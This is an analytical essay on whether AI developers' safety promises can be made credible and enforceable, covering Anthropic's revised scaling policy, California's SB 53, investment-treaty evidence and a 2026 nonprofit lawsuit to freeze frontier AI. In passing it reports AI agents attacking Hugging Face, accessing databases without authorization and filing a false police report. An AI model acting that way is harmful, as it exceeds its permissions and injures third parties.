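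At first, only about a third of participants chose the community with sanctions. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other community had collapsed. Participants could see how both communities were doing and switch every round. Frontier developers cannot try out a sanctioning regime 30 times at low stakes, so their initial reluctance could last much longer.

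Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied a harder case in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, where an institution binds only those who join. Participants in groups of four each decided whether to join an institution that would punish members for contributing too little. Those willing to join then voted, and the institution formed only if they all agreed. Anyone who stayed out shared the benefits and could not be punished.

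In one version, each of the four players received 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot. If three members each put in a token, they would each get back 1.2 tokens, more than the one they gave up. The fourth player, who stayed out, would also get 1.2 tokens and keep its own, for a total of 2.2. Leaving aside the institution's small running cost, three players who cared only about their own earnings should have set it up without the fourth. But participants often voted such partial institutions down, and most of the institutions they set up included all four players.

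So people may reject a limit that would benefit them if someone else gets to ignore it. Company boards may care less about fairness than experimental participants do, but companies that join an AI agreement can also lose customers to a competitor that stays out. Both experiments guaranteed that the sanctions would work, so they don't show how people would behave if they doubted the sanctions.

### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

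Anthropic's safety framework is the best documented case of a developer tying its promises to its rivals' behaviour. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever other developers did. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

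An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly concern "highly capable" models. These are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
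- **Competitors are safe.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay if it has to.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two promises fit the worked example well. A developer with a large lead loses little by holding back alone, and one whose competitors are all demonstrably safe has the assurance it needs. But Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when it would lose the most by holding back alone and probably also when the danger is greatest. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, still contains an appendix on competitors.

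The policy is weaker evidence that Anthropic doubted its rivals' promises would be enforced. Anthropic's stated concern was that others might go ahead without strong safeguards, whether or not they had promised any, and a private party cannot enforce a promise that a rival never made. Anthropic preferred to have third parties, perhaps under national regulation, judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

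In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the think tank RAND had judged the highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Suing a rival would not make biological tests clearer or model weights easier to protect.

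Anthropic's statements to the press emphasized competition more. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for an unpopular decision.

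The revision may have made the assurance problem worse. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some outsiders now considered developers' safety commitments worthless. If a developer known for caution can drop its main promise without penalty, its rivals have less reason to trust the next promise.

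### What Anthropic did alone, and what it left to others

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked the phrase in his title to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of frontier developers. Employees cannot commit their companies, so the letter is better evidence of what staff want than of why boards hold back.

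Amodei was responding to the growing use of AI to build better AI, and to a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said the other two required coordination, some of which would need government support because antitrust law may treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction of output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns.

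Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguished Amodei's commitment, which binds his own company, from his demands, which bind its competitors too. This split is roughly what the assurance problem predicts. A company that admits evaluators spends money and gives up confidentiality, but it does not have to fall behind, as it would if it limited its pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the general idea but doubted that research itself would slow.

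Amodei also argued for law over voluntary limits. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be most effective because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Because laws take time, he wanted companies to agree on standards in the meantime, with the evaluators checking compliance.

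On 30 November Anthropic went further without waiting for anyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented the company's new measures as first steps towards a law he was proposing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days.

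The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the assurance argument, in which a developer does nothing until its rivals are bound. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google kept releasing models that autumn. The waiting periods fit a weaker version, in which a developer does less until its rivals are bound, because the wait Anthropic accepted alone was roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wanted imposed on everyone. Some of the difference may be unrelated to rivals, since the 14-day wait is an experiment and Anthropic might lengthen it later.

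It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objected that nobody outside the company could verify the original date or the new one. It also quoted the registration document for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". That warning deserves some weight, because a company can face liability for misleading investors. Yet investors did not panic. Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors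 viewed the delay.

### Profit, disbelief and China

Commercial gain could also explain much of this behaviour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader benefits if everyone slows down and the order stays the same. *The American Conservative* argued that heavy regulation would burden newcomers more than established companies.

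This does not rule out an assurance problem. The payoff of 3 that a developer gets from mutual restraint may be partly or entirely profit, but the developer would still want to know that its rivals were bound. Its motive matters more for the kind of limit it will support. A company that mainly wants to protect its lead should favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Amodei's proposals do not obviously fit this pattern, since the authorities could block Anthropic's own models. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the regulations. But a rich company can bear these burdens more easily than a start-up, so the proposals do not settle whether Anthropic mainly wants to protect its lead.

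Other companies may think a joint slowdown is unnecessary. Zuckerberg has expressed doubts about the need for one. If mutual restraint is worth only 0.5 to Meta and mutual racing is worth 1, Meta will not sign at any value of *e*, because even perfect enforcement against its rivals would leave it worse off. It would slow down only if it saw evidence that the risk was higher than it had thought, or if a law required it to.

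Competition with China poses an assurance problem because American law can barely reach Chinese rivals. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Even a treaty would be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express observed that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a more powerful AI looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

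### Rivals beyond the reach of an American lawsuit

A private plaintiff in the United States could probably sue a Chinese developer over products it sells there, but might not be able to stop a training run in China, because no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. State-run AI projects in either country would also be hard for a private plaintiff to stop. Foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts, apart from exceptions such as commercial activity, and the US government can be sued only where it has consented. Private enforcement would also miss American companies that have promised nothing or are too small for the main duties in the state statutes.

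A rival beyond the reach of enforcement matters less if it is far behind. Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up about half of a six-month lead, and a second wait for the next generation of models would use up the rest. The real loss would be smaller, because other research could continue during the wait. Enforcement that reached only American developers could therefore make them willing to accept a short joint delay, but it would do much less to make them willing to promise a pause until a difficult safety problem was solved.

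## Does the prospect of lawsuits make developers promise less?

Private enforcement binds a developer as well as its rivals. The more people can sue over a promise, the more believable it is, but the riskier it is to make. A developer that doesn't want that risk can refuse to promise anything, or it can narrow the promise, for example by committing to test the models it sells but not those it uses internally. It can also use vaguer words, such as "appropriate testing", or reserve the right to change the promise later.

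### What an enforceable promise costs

A developer that intends to keep its promise gains from making it when

*B* ≥ *C* + *m* × *L*.

*B* is the benefit of being believed, such as extra sales to cautious customers. *C* is the cost of compliance, including the freedom the company gives up. *m* is the number of mistaken or opportunistic suits the company expects, and *L* is what each one costs in legal fees, settlements and executives' time. Justified suits do not appear because a company that keeps its promise faces none.

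Private enforcement tends to raise *B* and *m* together. Suppose a developer is choosing between a broad promise to test its models for "all serious risks" and a narrow promise to have an outside laboratory run one named biological test before each release. The yearly figures, in millions of dollars, might look like this:

| Promise | Who can sue | Benefit of being believed | Compliance | Unjustified suits | Net gain |
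|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Attorney general only | 40 | 15 | 2 | 23 |
| Narrow | Attorney general only | 22 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Broad | Private parties too | 60 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Narrow | Private parties too | 30 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

If only the attorney general can enforce promises, the developer makes the broad one. If private parties can also sue, customers believe both promises more, but the broad one attracts suits over what counts as a serious risk, so the developer switches to the narrow one. It would promise nothing only if unjustified suits cost more than $45 million a year under the broad promise and more than $20 million a year under the narrow one.

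A developer that expects to break its promise will promise freely if nobody can sue, because it gets much of *B* and bears almost none of *C*. Making the promise enforceable may deter the developer, but the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it expected to break.

Vague wording does not always protect a company from lawsuits. A promise of "appropriate testing" is hard to breach if a judge defers to the company's view of what is appropriate, but easy to sue over if a jury decides. A developer that promises a specific test gives a plaintiff a simple case if it skips the test, but if it ran the test, it can defeat an unfounded suit by producing the result.

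### States that let investors sue them

Bilateral investment treaties are the best-documented case of a party letting private outsiders sue it so that they will believe its promises. A government that wants a foreign company to build a mine will promise to treat the company fairly. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it. The government is then tempted to break a promise that was easy to make earlier, and a developer that has promised to pause faces the same temptation when the time comes.

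Under most modern bilateral investment treaties, a foreign company can take the host government to international arbitration, often without trying the country's own courts first. The company typically chooses one of the three arbitrators and has a say in choosing another. Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. There were 389 by the end of the 1980s and 2,181 by 2002 (Neumayer and Spess, 2005, *Do bilateral investment treaties increase foreign direct investment to developing countries?*). There are now more than 3,000.

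The prospect of lawsuits did not stop states from promising to protect investors. Neumayer and Spess describe one explanation, from the legal scholar Andrew Guzman. Developing countries resisted strong investor protection when they negotiated as a group, but each could draw capital away from the others by offering it alone. AI developers competing to sell to banks and hospitals might likewise promise more than their rivals, if those customers care enough about safety promises to pay for them.

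It is less clear that the treaties brought states the foreign investment they wanted. Neumayer and Spess studied up to 119 developing countries from 1970 to 2001, comparing each country with itself over time. They scored each country's treaties on a scale that ran from 0 to 99, giving more weight to treaties with countries that invest a lot abroad. A rise of 27 points (one standard deviation) predicted between 43.7 and 93.2 percent more foreign investment. But they could not reliably rule out that growing investment led countries to sign treaties, because their only safeguard was to use the previous year's treaties to predict each year's investment. Modest changes to their method also make much of the effect statistically insignificant.

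*Do bilateral investment treaties attract foreign direct investment?* (Hallward-Driemeier, 2003), however, found no significant increase in investment after a pair of countries signed a treaty. The study covered investment from 20 rich countries in 31 developing ones between 1980 and 2000. Treaties seemed to work better alongside good domestic institutions than in place of them. If the same is true of AI, enforceable promises will most help developers that people already trust.

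*Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, 2020) combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, including 1,290 for bilateral investment treaties. It measured how closely treaties and investment move together when other factors stay fixed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average for bilateral treaties was 0.047, falling to 0.014 among the 146 estimates from samples large enough to detect a small effect reliably. Three quarters of published effects in economics exceed 0.07, so Brada and colleagues treated the effect as practically zero. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. An earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies, *Economic Impact of Investment Agreements* (Bellak, 2015), reached a similar conclusion. On average, a treaty was associated with 4 to 13 percent more investment before Bellak corrected for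 publication bias, and with only about 2.3 percent more in yearly investment flows afterwards.

These averages are an imperfect test of private enforcement because they mix treaties that let investors sue over almost anything with treaties that barely let them sue. Walter (2017), in *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?*, scored the dispute-settlement clauses of 1,676 treaties and found that stronger clauses were associated with more investment. Desbordes, in *A Granular Approach to the Effects of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, found a large positive effect for treaties that give investors access to arbitration. A government that accepts strong clauses may also be trying to attract investors in other ways, so some of this effect may not come from the clauses. Still, both results suggest that the right to sue matters more than the treaty's other promises. Brada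 and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a real effect that current methods are too weak to detect.

### How states reacted to being sued

Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, found that developing countries that signed investment treaties often ignored the risk of costly claims until an investor brought one against them. South Africa, for instance, reconsidered its treaties after European mining investors challenged its rules on black economic empowerment, although that case ended in a settlement. Poulsen and Aisbett compare this pattern to how people neglect rare but serious dangers when no vivid example comes to mind.

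Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, tested the pattern on 2,043 treaties and found 177 renegotiations by 2010. Their model predicts that about 15 percent of treaties would be renegotiated within 30 years if neither country had faced a claim, and about 25 percent if the two countries had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. Governments learned almost entirely from their own disputes, as an increase in claims worldwide had no such effect.

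Renegotiation doesn't always weaken a promise. China gave investors stronger protection after the number of disputes rose in the late 1990s, partly because its own companies were investing abroad. But Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, measured how much room investment treaties left governments to regulate, and found that claims led states to renegotiate for more room or end the treaty. Renegotiation and termination had affected about 300 treaties by then, roughly a tenth of the total. India, which reacted more strongly than most, faced 12 arbitration disputes in 2015 and notified 57 countries in July 2016 that it was ending its treaties with them.

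Some of the claims were opportunistic. Philip Morris challenged Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes under a treaty with Hong Kong, after moving ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong company. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of rights, but Australia recovered only part of its costs. The rest, which Australia had to pay despite winning, corresponds to *m* × *L* in the formula above.

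When states rewrote their promises to investors, they often made them more precise. Early treaties used broad phrases such as "fair and equitable treatment" and left arbitrators to decide what they meant. Later treaties defined the terms more closely and added exceptions for security or social policy. *Last Year's Model?*, a conference paper on treaty templates, found that experience of arbitration changed the substantive rules states offered but not the clauses on dispute settlement. Investors could still sue those states, but on narrower grounds.

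Frontier developers would probably react to lawsuits sooner than states do. Their large legal departments follow suits against competitors. They can also rewrite a safety framework in weeks, whereas most investment treaties run for at least ten years before a state can withdraw. A single large judgment against one developer could lead all the others to cut back their promises within months.

### Promises that are easy to keep

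A developer can avoid most of these costs by promising only what it would do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem for treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that many treaties require little, so the fact that states usually comply even when nobody punishes violations does not show that enforcement matters little, as other scholars had concluded. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deep treaty, so violations need stronger punishment. High compliance with a shallow treaty therefore does not show whether states would comply with a deep one.

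This argument gives a reason for enforcement as well as a reason for caution about it. Without a credible punishment, developers will break demanding promises when tempted, so weak enforcement limits how much anyone can usefully promise. But a developer that writes its own promise and can be sued over it has good reason to promise little. If every developer complies, an observer will not know whether the suits worked or the promises were easy to keep.

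The threat of enforcement also affects who makes promises. In *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, Hathaway (2007) examined more than 160 countries over several decades. Among democracies, where courts, journalists and opposition parties can hold a government to a treaty, countries with poor human rights records were less likely to join than countries with good ones. Among less democratic countries, a poor record did not reduce the chance of joining, because governments had little reason to fear enforcement.

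If the same is true of AI, strong enforcement would discourage the careless developers whose behaviour most needs to change from signing. Customers could still use the remaining signatures to choose between developers, but someone living near a laboratory where a misused model could help create a pathogen needs the careless developers to change too. A law covering every developer would protect that person much better than a voluntary promise that only careful companies make.

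### Safety frameworks under SB 53

California's SB 53 offers a rough test because it made voluntary safety frameworks enforceable on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and lists the topics it must cover, but each company decides how strict its commitments are. If enforceability discourages ambitious promises, frameworks should have become narrower or vaguer around that date.

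Anthropic responded by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. On 19 December 2025 the company became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It also sets tiers for judging how dangerous a model is, and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy", even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. Under both the February and August 2026 versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic will use separate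 documents to address regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it.

The division could be a legal precaution. If the statute's penalties apply only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can put its more ambitious ideas in the voluntary policy and change them without breaking the law. The division could also have an innocent explanation. A document written for regulators has to cover topics that a company might not put in its own policy, and Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

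Whether the precaution would work is also uncertain. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so an attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy fits the definition too. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might also cover false claims about the voluntary policy.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause from its voluntary policy. Despite the timing, the fact that this policy was separate from the framework SB 53 requires suggests that the company was not acting out of fear of enforcement. If Anthropic believed that SB 53 did not reach the voluntary policy, the statute gave the company no reason to weaken that policy. Its stated reasons, mainly competition and the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities, explain the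 change without any fear of lawsuits. In December Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon such commitments "quietly". The statute did not stop the company from abandoning the pause pledge openly.

Developers were also reserving the right to relax their promises before anyone could penalize them for a breach. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's governor did not sign SB 53 until that September. It is similarly hard to blame the statute for loose wording, although OpenAI and a watchdog have since disagreed over what a passage in OpenAI's framework requires.

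The evidence that SB 53 made developers promise less is thin. Even a line-by-line comparison of every framework would leave doubt, because only a handful of companies meet the revenue threshold, the law took effect for all of them on the same day, and competition was intensifying meanwhile. SB 53 also relies on the attorney general for penalties, so a change in the frameworks would be weak evidence about the effect of private suits. The law is linked to private suits only indirectly. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects that consumers could use the published disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair and deceptive practices. A cautious lawyer might trim a framework for that reason.

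### Which enforcement clauses developers accept

SB 53 replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and let the attorney general seek penalties when a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so a company that spent $1 billion on that computing power could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million. Under SB 53, the same company would pay at most $1 million per violation.

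OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow pre-harm enforcement, and after they amended the bill, it told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The reaction to SB 53 was milder. IAPP noted that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed it, though the Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, did. Anthropic endorsed the bill, partly because developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

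Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it allows penalties before anyone is hurt, which Anthropic had wanted to limit in 2024. One explanation is that early enforcement worries a developer less when the fine is small and the developer writes the standard. But SB 53 and the 2024 bill also differed on audits and much else, and the politics of AI had changed in the meantime. Neither bill gave the public a general right to sue over a broken safety promise, so comparing them cannot show how much developers would give up to avoid such a right.

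Anthropic also said that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. By Downs and colleagues' definition, such a law is shallow, at least at first. Anthropic argued, as quoted by IAPP, that without the law developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". On this view, SB 53 becomes deeper as competition intensifies, because developers would otherwise have stopped doing what they promised. This is plausible for publishing test results and reporting incidents, which the statute requires whatever a developer's framework says, but less so for the strictness of the tests, which a developer under pressure can relax by revising its framework.

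When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it repeated its call for a federal law that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework or to punish employees who raise concerns. The company's list of core principles did not include a private right to sue, but Amodei has since argued that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These positions are compatible, since a company may accept that victims can sue after an accident and still not want strangers to sue over a skipped test that hurt nobody.

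Opponents of private suits make the cost argument more directly. Business groups often cite the wave of suits under Illinois's biometric-privacy law. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a Washington think tank, called private rights of action in state AI bills "vigilante actions" and argued that state officials already have the tools to protect people from fraudulent or unfair uses of AI. That argument is strongest for ordinary consumer fraud, where officials have long experience and victims can complain, but weaker when a developer secretly skips a safety test, because there may be no victim to alert officials.

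### When a narrower promise is worth more

Losing some breadth may be a price worth paying. Suppose a broad voluntary promise would prevent a certain amount of harm if the developer kept it, and a narrow binding promise would prevent a share *s* of that amount. If the developer would keep the broad promise with probability *k* and the narrow one with probability *n*, the narrow promise prevents more harm when

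*s* × *n* > *k*.

A binding promise that covers 40 percent of the harm and is kept nine times in ten prevents 36 percent of the harm on average. That is better than a broad promise that the company would keep one time in four, but worse than one it would keep half the time. The relevant probabilities are those under pressure, when a rival is about to release a model and safety tests would cause a delay. A voluntary promise that a developer has kept for three years without such pressure may be much less likely to hold than its record suggests.

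The narrow promise also has to cover something dangerous that the developer might otherwise do. A binding commitment to publish a report within 30 days could have an *n* close to 1 and still prevent almost nothing. A commitment not to release a model until an outside laboratory has finished a particular biological test covers only one danger, but it applies when the developer is most tempted to skip the test.

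A developer can also make both a broad promise and a narrow, enforceable one, as Anthropic has. The narrow promise adds protection unless the company starts treating it as all it owes. A legislature can reduce the temptation to promise less by setting some requirements itself. Illinois, for example, requires a yearly audit of large developers, however little their frameworks promise.

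## Can citizens and advocacy groups sue over broken AI commitments?

No law in the United States or the European Union expressly lets members of the public sue a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework. Citizens and advocacy groups therefore have to rely on older laws about business practices and nuisance, or persuade a regulator to act. In November 2026, four American nonprofits used the older laws to ask a California judge to freeze the development of frontier AI.

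### The San Francisco lawsuit

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 12 November. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they asked for an order barring each developer from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. They also asked the court to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

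The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI
- trying to build AI that is as broadly capable as people, or more so
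- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

Meta declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had answered in court and no judge had ruled. The developers will probably file a demurrer first, arguing that the complaint fails even if all of its factual claims are true.

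The suit seeks to stop development rather than hold developers to their promises. None of the five practices is a breach of a safety framework, and the order would bind even a developer that had kept every promise. It would not stop a developer from skipping promised tests on a model no more capable than its existing ones.

The executives' statements in the complaint are also mostly warnings. They include Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A warning can help show that a company knew about a danger, but it does not commit the company to do anything.

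Even so, a plaintiff suing over a broken promise under the same law would face many of the same hurdles. The suit could also create a binding commitment if it settles, because a judge can turn the agreed terms into a court order.

### The public-nuisance theory

A practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another law. No California statute forbids building a more capable model, so the nonprofits argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance. California defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once.

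A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured her in a special way. The nonprofits may be able to avoid this rule by using nuisance as the unlawful act in an unfair-competition case, but they then have to meet unfair-competition law's own test for who can sue.

The best precedent for citizens and advocacy groups may be a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court upheld public nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. The decision shows that a company can create a public nuisance by the way it sells a product. But local governments brought that case, the paint was already on the walls, and doctors could measure the lead in children's blood.

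The nonprofits allege some past harm, including, according to EconoTimes, unauthorized access to databases and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents might justify an order to control AI agents better, but the case for a freeze depends mainly on much worse future harm. Judges can stop a nuisance before it happens, though they traditionally want evidence that the harm is likely and not merely possible.

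In 1996 the California Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim by a family who feared the electromagnetic fields from nearby power lines. The state's utilities commission had found too little evidence of danger, and the court would not let a jury contradict that finding. No regulator has reached a similar conclusion about frontier models, and the executives' own warnings suggest that the danger is real. But Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers the whole future of AI, and a judge would need evidence about what these five developers are about to do.

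Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the complaint, made a broader claim in the press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. He said it was "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". This is too strong. Carmakers can legally sell cars even though they know that some will kill people, because the legal test is generally whether a product is unreasonably dangerous, not whether it is perfectly safe.

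### Lost money or property

Since Proposition 64, a private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if she has lost money or property because of the challenged practice. A disaster that hasn't happened has not caused such a loss, so the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the dangers of the companies' models, as Boston 25 News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

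The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The health insurer Aetna had a policy of acting against doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, partly by advising doctors. The court held that this time could count as lost money or property, even though the association would have paid the same salaries without the policy.

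The ruling sets three main conditions: the group must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the group must have spent the resources on something other than the lawsuit. A child-safety group that drops a planned campaign so it can help schools deal with a dangerous chatbot probably qualifies, but one that spends the same money suing the chatbot's developer does not.

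Some of the four nonprofits may have stronger claims than others. The Alliance for Secure AI already works on AI risk, so developers could argue that its spending on that risk was part of its ordinary work. EconoTimes singles out Irreplaceable for having shifted resources, and one plaintiff with a valid loss may be enough for the case to continue. The plaintiffs also need to connect their losses to each defendant. If a group spent money responding to an attack by another company's agents, it is not obvious that Meta caused the expense.

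The loss required to sue can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they would not otherwise have bought them. A nonprofit that has spent a few thousand dollars on staff time might therefore be able to seek an order that would cost developers billions, though a judge would probably be cautious about granting one.

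### Could a nonprofit use SB 53?

A plaintiff seeking to enforce a promise could cite SB 53 instead of nuisance law, since the statute requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. But only the attorney general can sue for the statute's penalties.

*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) suggests that plaintiffs can sometimes use state law to sue over violations of a federal statute they cannot enforce directly. Customers accused the bank of violating the federal Truth in Savings Act, which requires banks to disclose fees and interest rates clearly. Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that act, but the California Supreme Court let the customers base an unfair-competition claim on the alleged violation. It reasoned that they were enforcing California's law, which has its own remedies, and that Congress had not meant to prevent this.

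The same reasoning could apply to SB 53. The word "only" appears in a sentence about civil penalties, which a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law cannot collect. She can get an injunction, and sometimes restitution of money the defendant took from her. SB 53 also leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact. California's consumer-privacy act blocks such suits by stating that its provisions cannot serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law, but SB 53 has no such provision.

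Developers would reply that the legislature deliberately gave enforcement to a public official. Incident reports go to the state in confidence, and an attorney general can weigh a breach against security concerns unknown to a plaintiff. Developers could also cite *Zhang v. Superior Court*, decided on the same day as *Rose*. There the California Supreme Court said that plaintiffs could not use the Unfair Competition Law to get around a ban on private suits under the state's insurance-practices statute, although they could sue if the same conduct broke other laws. But an earlier decision had ruled out all private suits under that statute, whereas the text of SB 53 restricts only suits for penalties. The plaintiff's reading therefore seems better, but it remains uncertain until a court rules.

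Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to get an outside biological test before every release, then skips the test for two models in a row. A biosecurity nonprofit delays its other work and spends $40,000 testing the second model itself. The nonprofit could argue that it lost money, that the developer broke SB 53, and that a judge should forbid the next release until the outside test is complete. The judge would not have to decide whether frontier AI as a whole is too dangerous.

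This claim could still fail. The nonprofit would need to know about the skipped tests, and it would have to show that the developer was likely to skip another, because an injunction is meant to prevent future violations. The developer could also remove the promise from its framework before the trial. If the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy, the nonprofit would first have to persuade the court that SB 53 covers that policy.

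### What a California judge might order

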